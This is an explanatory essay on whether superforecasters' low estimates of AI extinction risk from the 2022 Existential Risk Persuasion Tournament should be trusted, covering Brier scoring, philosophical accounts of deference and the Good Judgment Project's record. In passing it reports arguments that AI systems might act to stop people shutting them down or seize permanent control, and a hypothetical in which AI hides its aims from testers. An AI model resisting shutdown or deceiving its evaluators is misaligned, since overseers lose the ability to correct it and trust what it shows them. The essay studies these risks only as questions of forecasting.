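# Should superforecasters' low estimates of AI extinction risk be trusted?

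## Who are the superforecasters, and what have they said about AI extinction?

Superforecasters are people whose probability estimates for world events have proved unusually accurate over many questions. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led from 2011. The project and the forecasting platform that grew out of it certified their most accurate forecasters as superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, asked a group of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Their median estimate for the period up to 2100 was 0.38%, while the median among AI experts in the same study was 3%.

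Some people fear that AI systems more capable than humans could kill nearly everyone, either by pursuing goals their makers never intended or because somebody misuses them. There is no agreed way to calculate the chance of this. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with FRI, lists other estimates for roughly the next century that range from 0.0005% to 10%, though their definitions differ. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director says that speakers at policy hearings and workshops on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely give a probability. Someone who cannot judge the technical arguments may well want to use the superforecasters' figure, because they have a measured forecasting record and most people in the dispute do not.

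### Earning the title

The Good Judgment Project began as an entry in a contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, which had several teams forecast the same geopolitical questions and compared their accuracy. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the subjects ranged from events in the East China Sea to changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The winner was whoever moved their probabilities fastest toward 0 for events that did not happen and toward 1 for events that did, without overshooting. The questions typically closed within months or a year or so.

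The Good Judgment Project won by a wide margin. While competing, it picked out its most accurate members, roughly the top 2%, as the first superforecasters and grouped them into teams. According to the Longterm Wiki, there were five teams of 12 people each.

The title "superforecaster" is evidence of skill on mostly political and economic questions over short periods, and nobody has earned it by forecasting anything eight decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes superforecasters' record as one of accuracy "over short time horizons", which in practice means up to two years.

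### Scoring a probability

A forecaster in these contests gives a probability and can revise it as news comes in. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a prime minister will lose office this year, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if that happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is the average over many questions. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

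The score squares errors so that a forecaster who wants a low average score does best by stating the probability they believe. If they believe the probability is *p* and state *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*.

Calibration is a narrower measure of skill. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events she gives a 10% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. For example, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. That 30% is a base rate, the frequency of an event in some class of past cases (the reference class). Superforecasters commonly start from a base rate and then adjust for the details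 of the case.

The first difficulty is choosing a reference class. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most forecasters took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, because no nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as separate cases. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. AI has caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, so any base rate has to come from a more distant class of events.

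The Brier score is also of little help for extinction by 2100. Most of the forecasters will be dead by then, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Even if someone could score them, the results would barely separate the two camps. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% would score about 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% would score 0.0009, a difference that one ordinary political question could outweigh.

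FRI's substitute was reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The hope is that the best way to predict careful people's answers is to think carefully about the question oneself. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to this method or to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, and the two groups were equally accurate. That test needed questions with known answers, however, so it cannot show that the method works on questions about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a March 2022 proposal that recommends the method, allows that the gains might reach no further than a planning horizon of one to five years.

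### The 2022 tournament

The AI estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts recruited for their knowledge of AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. (Hadshar's summary swaps the two totals, but its own table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.) About 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and the AI experts' medians are based only on their forecasts.

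Participants answered 59 questions, many of them for several dates, in four stages. They worked first alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, so that people who disagreed had to read one another's arguments before forecasting again. The forecasts that FRI reports come from the final stage. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the results, says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

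Each team also had to write up its main arguments, and FRI gave prizes for good written reasons as well as for accuracy. FRI could score forecasts for dates up to 2030 against what actually happened, but it relied on reciprocal scoring for later dates. Together, these prizes and scoring methods gave participants a financial reason to persuade their opponents and to understand their opponents' beliefs, which is more than an ordinary opinion survey offers.

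The definitions were strict. An AI catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of all humans (about 800 million people in 2022) within five years. AI extinction meant that AI wipes humanity out or reduces it to fewer than 5,000 people. Much of what worries AI researchers meets neither definition, such as a future in which AI systems take permanent control but leave most people alive. The 0.38% figure covers only extinction as defined here, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known estimate of 10% covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

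### The estimates

Hadshar reports these median forecasts from the end of the tournament. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so a few extreme answers have little effect on it.

| Event | Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
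| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalled the estimates of extinction risk from AI as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the medians for extinction from all causes combined.

The two groups disagreed about when AI might cause extinction as well as how likely it was. The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100, 37 times for 2050, and 200 times for 2030. The experts placed over a third of their risk before 2050, compared with less than a tenth for the superforecasters. So in 2022, a good part of the disagreement was about how soon AI could become dangerous at all.

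Individual forecasts also vary widely around the median. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* pools the individual answers from both groups and expresses them as annual risks. Converted back into totals for 2023 to 2100, the median answer is about 1%, the 5th percentile is around one in a million, and the 95th percentile is about 37%. The highest forecast is around 92%. These figures exclude seven people who answered exactly zero. Six of them were superforecasters, which is odd because superforecasters are trained to be wary of certainty.

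The superforecasters' median of 0.38% seems to depend heavily on which of them are counted. After the tournament, 78 of them filled in a further survey, and Hadshar gives the tournament median for just those 78 as 0.225%. Leaving out about ten forecasters therefore lowered the median by two fifths, so the second digit of 0.38% isn't very meaningful, and perhaps the first isn't either. But the gap between the groups remains, because the experts who answered the same survey had a median of 2%.

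A deeper doubt is whether people can express very small probabilities at all. Karger says researchers do not know how to elicit them. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that asking about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude. When readers of the announcement seized on this result, an FRI employee replied that superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities and experts mostly had settled views beforehand, so the effect on them was probably smaller. That seems likely, but FRI had not tested it on either group, and a much smaller effect could still matter for a number like 0.38%.

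### AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

The superforecasters did take some catastrophic risks seriously. They gave a 9% chance that some catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction from any cause. The experts' median estimates were 20% and 6%.

For nuclear war, the superforecasters' median was 4% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 0.074% for extinction, against 8% and 0.55% among nuclear experts. They therefore thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, and AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. They were calmer about disease. For engineered pathogens their medians were 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction, and for natural ones 1% and 0.0018%. (FRI collected the pathogen figures in the survey after the tournament, because its funders worried that open discussion might spread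 dangerous ideas.)

According to FRI's announcement, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, with a gap of almost ten points on AI catastrophe and four on nuclear catastrophe. As a ratio, the experts' probability of catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters' for AI and only twice for nuclear war, but their probability of extinction was about eight times as high for AI and more than seven times as high for nuclear war. So some of the disagreement between the groups is about extinction in general rather than AI in particular.

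The written reasons help explain why the superforecasters' estimates were so low. Teams with low forecasts focused on the logistics of killing everyone. One pointed out that around two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number perhaps ten thousand, and another asked why an AI system would hunt down remote groups that could not threaten it. Some forecasters thought that existing methods would never produce powerful enough AI without new breakthroughs, or noted that enthusiasts had often promised such AI before. Those with higher forecasts answered that AI systems might improve themselves quickly and might act first to prevent people from shutting them down. They also expected such systems to invent weapons that nobody has yet thought of.

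The logistical argument is strong against extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, but much weaker against a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Yet the groups were far apart on that question too. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters expected roughly one AI catastrophe in six to end in extinction, and AI experts roughly one in four. These ratios are fairly close, so most of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI will cause a catastrophe on that scale.

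The superforecasters did not dismiss AI risk, despite their low estimates. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, FRI asked the superforecasters to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, and they put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests the answers differed because they saw AI as underfunded for the size of the risk.

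### Four months of argument

FRI designed the tournament partly to find out whether argument would bring the groups together. The announcement reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports that neither side materially moved the other.

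They find this puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners who treated the other side's views as evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already thought, and no result could embarrass them for decades. To support the second explanation, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This evidence counts more against the worried side than against the superforecasters. It does not explain why the superforecasters also kept their views, and a person with a correct but unusual view about the distant future could also make extreme forecasts only for the long range.

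Participants have offered a more mundane explanation. In the discussion under FRI's announcement, several describe slow exchanges in comment threads among a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another had wanted to set up calls so that people could examine one another's assumptions. By their account, the tournament was a weak test of persuasion. But FRI later brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views on AI risk for a closer exchange. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that after 50 to 100 hours of work each, the people in this second group largely understood one another's arguments but had still hardly converged.

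The two groups could not agree on a single estimate of extinction risk, and the results so far don't show whose estimate is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 XPT questions that had come due, on which the groups were about equally accurate. The extinction question will stay open for the rest of the century. The superforecasters stand out for their record on other questions, about elections, conflicts and economies over a matter of months. Does that record give an outsider good enough reason to adopt their estimate of 0.38%?

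## When is it reasonable to adopt someone else's probability?

People often adopt other people's probabilities. If a weather forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, most listeners become about 60% confident of rain without looking at the data themselves. Philosophers call this deference, and it can be complete or partial. Listeners can defer sensibly without understanding meteorology, but they need some reason to trust the forecaster. Such a reason is much easier to find for forecasts of tomorrow's weather than for forecasts about the year 2100.

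### What a novice can check

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson who has no opinion she trusts can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what third parties think of the experts (including their credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five kinds of evidence exist in some form for AI catastrophe, but none of it is strong.

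A novice can find plenty of arguments but cannot check most of the premises that matter, such as whether training can give an AI system lasting goals of its own. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something by watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more, though a polished debater can give the same impression. In the 2022 tournament, both sides had answers to the other's main points and hardly anyone changed their minds, so watching the debate does not help a novice much here.

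Counting heads is risky because experts copy one another. Suppose that X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The strength of their combined testimony is a ratio, which Goldman splits into two parts:

[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

The vertical bar means "given that". If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second part equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This can happen even if Y doesn't blindly follow X. Both camps in the tournament worked in teams, the superforecasters shared the habit of starting from base rates, and the AI experts had often read the same literature. Each camp therefore contains fewer independent opinions than people, and it would be a mistake to side with the superforecasters because there were 88 of them and 30 AI experts.

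Both sides have credentials, but not in forecasting AI catastrophe. A doctorate in machine learning certifies that someone can build and study AI systems, and the title of superforecaster certifies accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Satta, writing about expert witnesses, argues that testimony from outside a witness's own field counts against the witness's reliability. On AI catastrophe, almost everyone is outside their field to some degree. AI researchers have to guess how governments and armies would respond, while superforecasters have to guess how future AI systems would behave. Mizrahi is more skeptical, arguing in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If he is right, a credential without scored predictions behind it is worth little, which favors the superforecasters.

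Goldman illustrates how interests can bias research by citing a study of research on new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because agreement among colleagues is then no check on it. AI safety researchers get funding partly because other people think AI is dangerous, while employees of AI companies stand to gain financially if people think it isn't. Superforecasters have no such obvious stake in the answer.

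Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction that a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only a specialist can assess it today, but on the day anyone there can check it by looking up. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that other people don't, so a novice can identify an expert without becoming one.

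A novice can never usefully check forecasts of AI extinction against the outcome. They can only check forecasts on related questions, such as AI progress or political events, and then have to decide which questions are similar enough to count. *Evaluating expertise* describes an alternative for cases where the track record is missing or incomplete, which is to look at what makes an expert accurate and ask whether it would help with the new question. This is sensible, but it is harder for the novice, who has to judge methods as well as results.

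### The deference formula

Complete deference has an exact definition:

P(A | the expert's probability for A is *x*) = *x*

Here P is your own probability and A is any claim on the subject. The rule requires that your probability for A, given that the expert's is *x*, also be *x*. In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow compares this rule with one that has you adopt all of the expert's probabilities at once, and proves that the two differ only in one very peculiar kind of case.

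The formula has to hold for every value of *x*, which makes it much harder to satisfy than it looks. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that he would follow his weather forecaster if she were confident of snow, but would conclude that she had gone crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. Someone who adopts the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of AI extinction risk, but would have taken an estimate of 40% as proof that the tournament had gone wrong, isn't really deferring to them, because she already thought the risk was low. A worried person who would have welcomed 40% but rejects 0.38% isn't really deferring either. Elga concludes that complete deference is rarely reasonable, partly because nobody can be certain of having picked a good adviser.

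Often we know only roughly what probability an expert assigns. The formula then implies that yours should be the average of the expert's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. This matters for very small probabilities, which researchers don't know how to elicit well. Suppose you are 80% sure that the superforecasters' considered view is 0.4%, but think there is a 20% chance that a better way of asking would have produced 4%. Your probability should be 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 4%, or about 1.1%. If the alternative were 0.04%, the average would fall only to 0.33%. Doubt about an expert's tiny probability therefore tends to raise yours, even if the expert's figure is equally likely to be too high or too low.

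The formula also doesn't settle what to do when two experts disagree. A person could satisfy it for superforecasters and for AI experts separately and still not know what to believe when one group says 0.38% and the other says 3%. *How to serve two epistemic masters* gives an example in which someone can defer to two sources at once if she is flexible about how to combine their conflicting judgments, though she still has to choose a way of combining them.

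Good experts may also doubt whether they deserve deference. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that the most popular principles of deference become inconsistent when applied to such experts, and that the usual repair allows you to defer to someone you regard as an anti-expert. Any sensible forecaster would have such doubts about their own predictions for 2100. It seems best to treat the simple formula as an ideal case and to expect real deference to be partial.

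### More information or better judgment?

It may be reasonable to adopt someone's probability because she has more information or because she draws better conclusions from given information. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Hall (2004) calls the first kind of person a database expert and the second an analyst expert. He describes the analyst as someone "particularly good at evaluating the relevance of one proposition to another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*).

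The two call for different treatment. A database expert already knows everything you know, so you can take her probability as it stands. An analyst may not know what you know. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, while his forecaster, unaware of this, gives a 5% chance of rain. He trusts her judgment completely, but it would be silly for him to believe 5%. He should believe whatever she would say if she knew about the seeding. If E stands for your own evidence, the rule for an analyst is:

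P(A | E, and the analyst's probability for A given E is *x*) = *x*

One could apply this distinction directly to the dispute over AI. The AI researchers would be the database experts, because they know the technical facts, and the superforecasters would be the analysts, because they are good at turning facts into probabilities. An outsider would then get the facts from the researchers and ask the superforecasters what probability those facts support.

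In a hypothetical example, a superforecaster puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 0.4%, or odds of about 1 to 249. An outsider then learns from AI researchers that new systems often hide their aims from the people testing them, which the superforecaster has not heard. When told, the superforecaster judges this finding five times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. That raises the odds to about 5 to 249, or a probability of about 2%. The outsider should adopt this updated estimate rather than the original 0.4%.

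The factor of five is a judgment about how much the finding matters, and making it requires knowing how AI systems work. An AI researcher might choose twenty instead, which would raise the answer to 7.4%. If the superforecasters are the analysts, we should use their factor. But the researchers' technical knowledge is largely knowledge of what follows from what in their own field, which is an analyst's skill. So the work can't be neatly divided between the two groups at the step that decides the answer.

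AI researchers are not obviously better informed than superforecasters about wars, regulation or how quickly institutions react, all of which bear on whether an AI system could kill a tenth of humanity. In the tournament, the superforecasters also had months to read the experts' arguments before giving their final numbers. If they absorbed what they read, their 0.38% estimate already takes most of the experts' information into account, and an outsider who raises it because of that information would be counting it twice. If they didn't, the estimate leaves out much of what the experts know, and raising it could be reasonable.

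### Well calibrated overall, wrong on one subject

Even an excellent analyst may judge only some kinds of evidence well, and an overall record can hide this. Suppose a forecaster has given a 5% probability to each of 1,000 events.

| Subject | Forecasts of 5% | Events that happened | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and economics | 950 | 30 | 3.2% |
| New technology | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

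Her calibration is perfect overall, since exactly 5% of the events happened. But in the questions about new technology, events happened eight times as often as she predicted. Her average score would barely reveal the problem, because saying 40% on those questions would have improved her Brier score over all 1,000 forecasts by only 0.006. A client who saw her overall record and asked her about a new technology would be badly misled.

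This shows only that skill might not carry over to a new class of questions. Every question belongs to some narrow class on which the forecaster has no record, so if a new class were enough reason for doubt, a critic could dismiss any forecaster about anything. The critic also needs a reason to expect the new class to be different. For AI, there are at least two possible reasons: the technology may be changing faster than the things superforecasters usually predict, and human extinction has never happened.

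A run of poor forecasts on one subject is also hard to interpret. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* argues that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong someone's past judgments were, but not to how rational they were. A forecaster could reason well from the evidence she had and still be wrong about a whole group of related events. But an outsider who wants an accurate probability should care mostly about the errors, whether or not the forecaster was at fault.

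### The dispute over modesty

So far the outsider has had no view of her own. Many people who read about AI soon form one, and then have to decide how much weight to give it relative to other people's opinions.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and biosecurity researcher, defends a strong form of epistemic modesty. He distinguishes your own impression of a question, which can be as eccentric as you like, from what you should believe all things considered. In forming that belief, he argues, you should treat your impression as one opinion among many and give it no extra weight for being yours.

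Elga has a good argument for something close to this. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you start out thinking you are equally good at it. If you were 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, you would end up very confident that you were the better judge, without ever learning which horses won. That is absurd, so you should give your friend's opinion the same weight as your own.

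Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, rejects modesty as a general policy. He thinks institutions can make mistakes that an outsider can see, especially when nobody inside would gain by correcting them. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan. He considered its monetary policy much too tight, and he thinks later events proved the bank wrong. He also denies that people who reason well should give up their conclusions just because deluded people feel equally sure of theirs.

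The best reply to Lewis is that somebody has to decide whose opinions count, and modesty can't settle that. Theologians have probably thought hardest about whether God exists, and most of them believe he does, but most philosophers, who have also thought about it, don't. Similarly, deferring to the experts on AI extinction could mean adopting 0.38% or 3%, depending on who counts as an expert. Elga himself allows for such judgments. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and much else. Ann therefore doesn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion, and need not give her view equal weight. An AI researcher who thinks the superforecasters are wrong about how fast AI is improving could say the same about extinction. The danger is that people will listen mainly to those who already agree with them.

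One can reply to Yudkowsky that a few successes don't show that the policy works, since cranks can also cite times when the authorities were wrong. To know whether someone should overrule the experts, we would need to count every time he did so, including the times he doesn't mention. Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't help a person who has never studied AI, because she can't point to a specific mistake. She has to rely on somebody, so her choice is mostly about whom to trust.

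Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, wants people to defer less in general because he thinks deference leads to groupthink and fewer new ideas. But he would defer to someone with a visible track record in the exact domain of the question, or to members of a field that selects strongly for correct beliefs, like mathematics, where colleagues can check a proof. Failing these, he would defer to someone whose arguments keep turning out to be right, or someone honest and far more intelligent than he is. He thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI, so in his opinion their views on AI risk should have almost no influence on other people's.

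Larsen is right that we shouldn't automatically trust people on AI because they forecast elections well. But his two main conditions, applied evenly, also exclude the AI experts. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, and there is no field where people check beliefs about them the way mathematicians check proofs. The lack of a qualified expert also doesn't make one's own opinion any better, and several imperfect sources may still be more reliable. Larsen can answer that forecasts of AI progress are much closer to the domain in question than election forecasts are, and that superforecasters have done badly on them. That seems like the right kind of argument, but whether it succeeds depends on what the forecasts were.

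Anyone thinking of adopting the superforecasters' number can apply three tests, which the AI experts should face too. The first is relevant skill, meaning that the abilities that made people accurate before also work on AI and over decades. The second is relevant information, meaning that they knew enough about AI to apply good judgment to it. The third is freedom from skewed selection or incentives, meaning that neither how people joined the group nor what they stood to gain pushed its answer up or down. A group that fails one test may still deserve partial deference, just as the forecaster who hadn't heard about the cloud seeding was worth consulting once somebody told her about it.

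## What is the case for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates?

The first reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates is their track record. They are a small group who repeatedly out-forecast thousands of others under rules everyone knew in advance, and almost nobody else with an opinion on AI extinction has a comparable set of scored forecasts.

### The Good Judgment Project's results

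*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the IARPA contest, from September 2011 to April 2013. Five university-based teams forecast 199 events. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The Good Judgment Project started with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without 45 minutes of training in probability, and picked the first superforecasters at the end of the first year.

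The table shows average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The project added the squared errors for an event and for its opposite, so its scores run from 0 to 2. A 50% guess on a yes-or-no question therefore scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
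| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, but the superforecasters were still far ahead when Mellers and colleagues compared scores question by question.

With so many people forecasting, some will do well by luck, but lucky people should fall back toward the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters instead kept up their accuracy two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters,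 and roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their standing from year to year. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have finished in the top 2% again.

These results combine the effects of skill and better teammates, because the project gave people excellent teammates when it promoted them. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating the two. It uses 136 questions from the contest's fourth year, when some forecasters worked in teams and others traded alone in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability. In the team condition, the combined forecasts of 139 superforecasters scored 0.156, against 0.203 for 430 ordinary forecasters. In the markets, 122 superforecasters scored 0.173, against 0.215 for 404 ordinary traders. The superforecasters'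 advantage, which was 21% across both conditions, persisted when they had no teammates.

Atanasov and colleagues also measured discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. In the team condition, the superforecasters discriminated better than the ordinary crowd (0.44 against 0.37), but their combined forecasts were no better calibrated (errors of 0.009 and 0.008). Mellers and colleagues did find that elite teams improved calibration. The results probably differ because Mellers and colleagues looked at individuals, and a good formula for combining ordinary people's forecasts repairs most of their miscalibration. Either way, anyone who adopts the 0.38% figure is relying on calibration at the very bottom of the scale, where the superforecasters' advantage is least well established.

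The project as a whole beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to figures that AI Impacts quotes. The superforecasters were not the only reason, since the project also trained its ordinary forecasters and developed better ways to combine their answers.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

A more famous claim is that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts could read secret reports. David Ignatius reported a version of it in *The Washington Post* in November 2013, crediting a participant in the Good Judgment Project. The evidence usually cited is a study led by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, which compared the project with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

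However, Goldstein compared analysts with a mixture of superforecasters and ordinary forecasters from the project, not with superforecasters alone, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explain in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and they admit that imprecise wording on its website added to the confusion. The claim has persisted, with *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) repeating the 30% figure and Atanasov and colleagues still citing Goldstein in 2024 as evidence that superforecasters outperform analysts.

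The two sides also combined their opinions differently. The analysts traded in a market, while the project averaged individual probabilities, giving more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the result toward 0 or 1. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022) point out that the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when they traded in a market of their own. They also note that the plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The formula may therefore account for much of the 34.7%. Goldstein also chose that formula after seeing that it was the project's most accurate, though several others came within 2% of it.

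The analysts may not have been acting as experts, either. Christian Ruhl, commenting on Leech and Yagudin's review, notes that analysts specialize while the questions covered many topics, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the ruble.

Even after these corrections, the result is impressive. Volunteers without access to secret information matched professionals who had it, though most of those volunteers were not superforecasters. Indirect evidence suggests that a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market. A year later, the superforecasters had their own market, and it was about as accurate as the project's winning formula on the same questions. But this inference combines results from two different years, and nobody compared the two markets directly.

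### Generalists and specialists

For AI extinction, the important comparison is between skilled forecasters and domain experts. Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared the two. They are 99% confident that the forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but they found surprisingly few studies involving experts, and many of those were poor. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of around 3%.

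Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* provides good evidence that narrow specialization adds little to political forecasting. Its main experiment compared experts on a region with other highly educated experts working outside their own area, whom Tetlock called dilettantes. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. Many people remember the book as having settled whether to trust skilled forecasters over experts, but the experiment didn't include anyone selected for forecasting skill.

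Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research in the review doesn't include superforecasters, and that the best results come from combining them with experts. He is right that weak evidence for superforecasters' advantage over experts doesn't show that they have none. But dismissing the AI experts because superforecasters have outperformed experts depends on that advantage being real.

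Even a tie in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists would somewhat support trusting the superforecasters. If generalists can match specialists after reading up on a subject for a few weeks, the specialists' extra knowledge doesn't seem to improve their forecasts much, so an outsider shouldn't assume that the people who know most about AI give the most accurate probabilities. Leech and Yagudin think machine learning might be an exception, because predicting what larger systems will be able to do requires understanding them. But they give only a 40% probability to the group of claims that includes this one, and the evidence on AI itself needs separate treatment.

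What about skill that carries over from one subject to another? The contest's own questions covered a great many topics, and no superforecaster could have been a specialist in all of them. Mellers, Baker and colleagues went further and gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates a set of reasoning problems. One of them concerns a woman of 40 who has a positive mammogram. At her age 1% of women screened have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm in 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that she has cancer is

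0.01 × 0.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%.

Most people answer about 80% because they ignore how rare the disease is. Among superforecasters, 40% got within a percentage point of the right answer, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every kind of task.

This is modest evidence that superforecasters reason well in general, not just about elections. Three in five of them got the mammogram problem wrong, and their wrong answers were about as far off as everyone else's. The ordinary forecasters in the study had no training in probability and had worked alone, so training may explain some of the difference. The problems also included every number needed to solve them, whereas people arguing about AI mostly disagree about what the numbers are.

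### Clancy's three arguments

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asks whether faster science is worth the danger that somebody will engineer a deadly virus. His answer depends on whether he believes the experts or the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, because the annual extinction risk he derives from the experts' forecasts is 143 times the superforecasters'. He says he lacks the expertise to judge the participants' arguments himself, which puts him in much the same position as an outsider wondering about AI. He gives the superforecasters about a 75% chance of being right, for three reasons.

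The tournament participants who best predicted one another's forecasts also gave the lowest estimates of extinction risk. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were most accurate at this put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a sign that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments ended up less worried.

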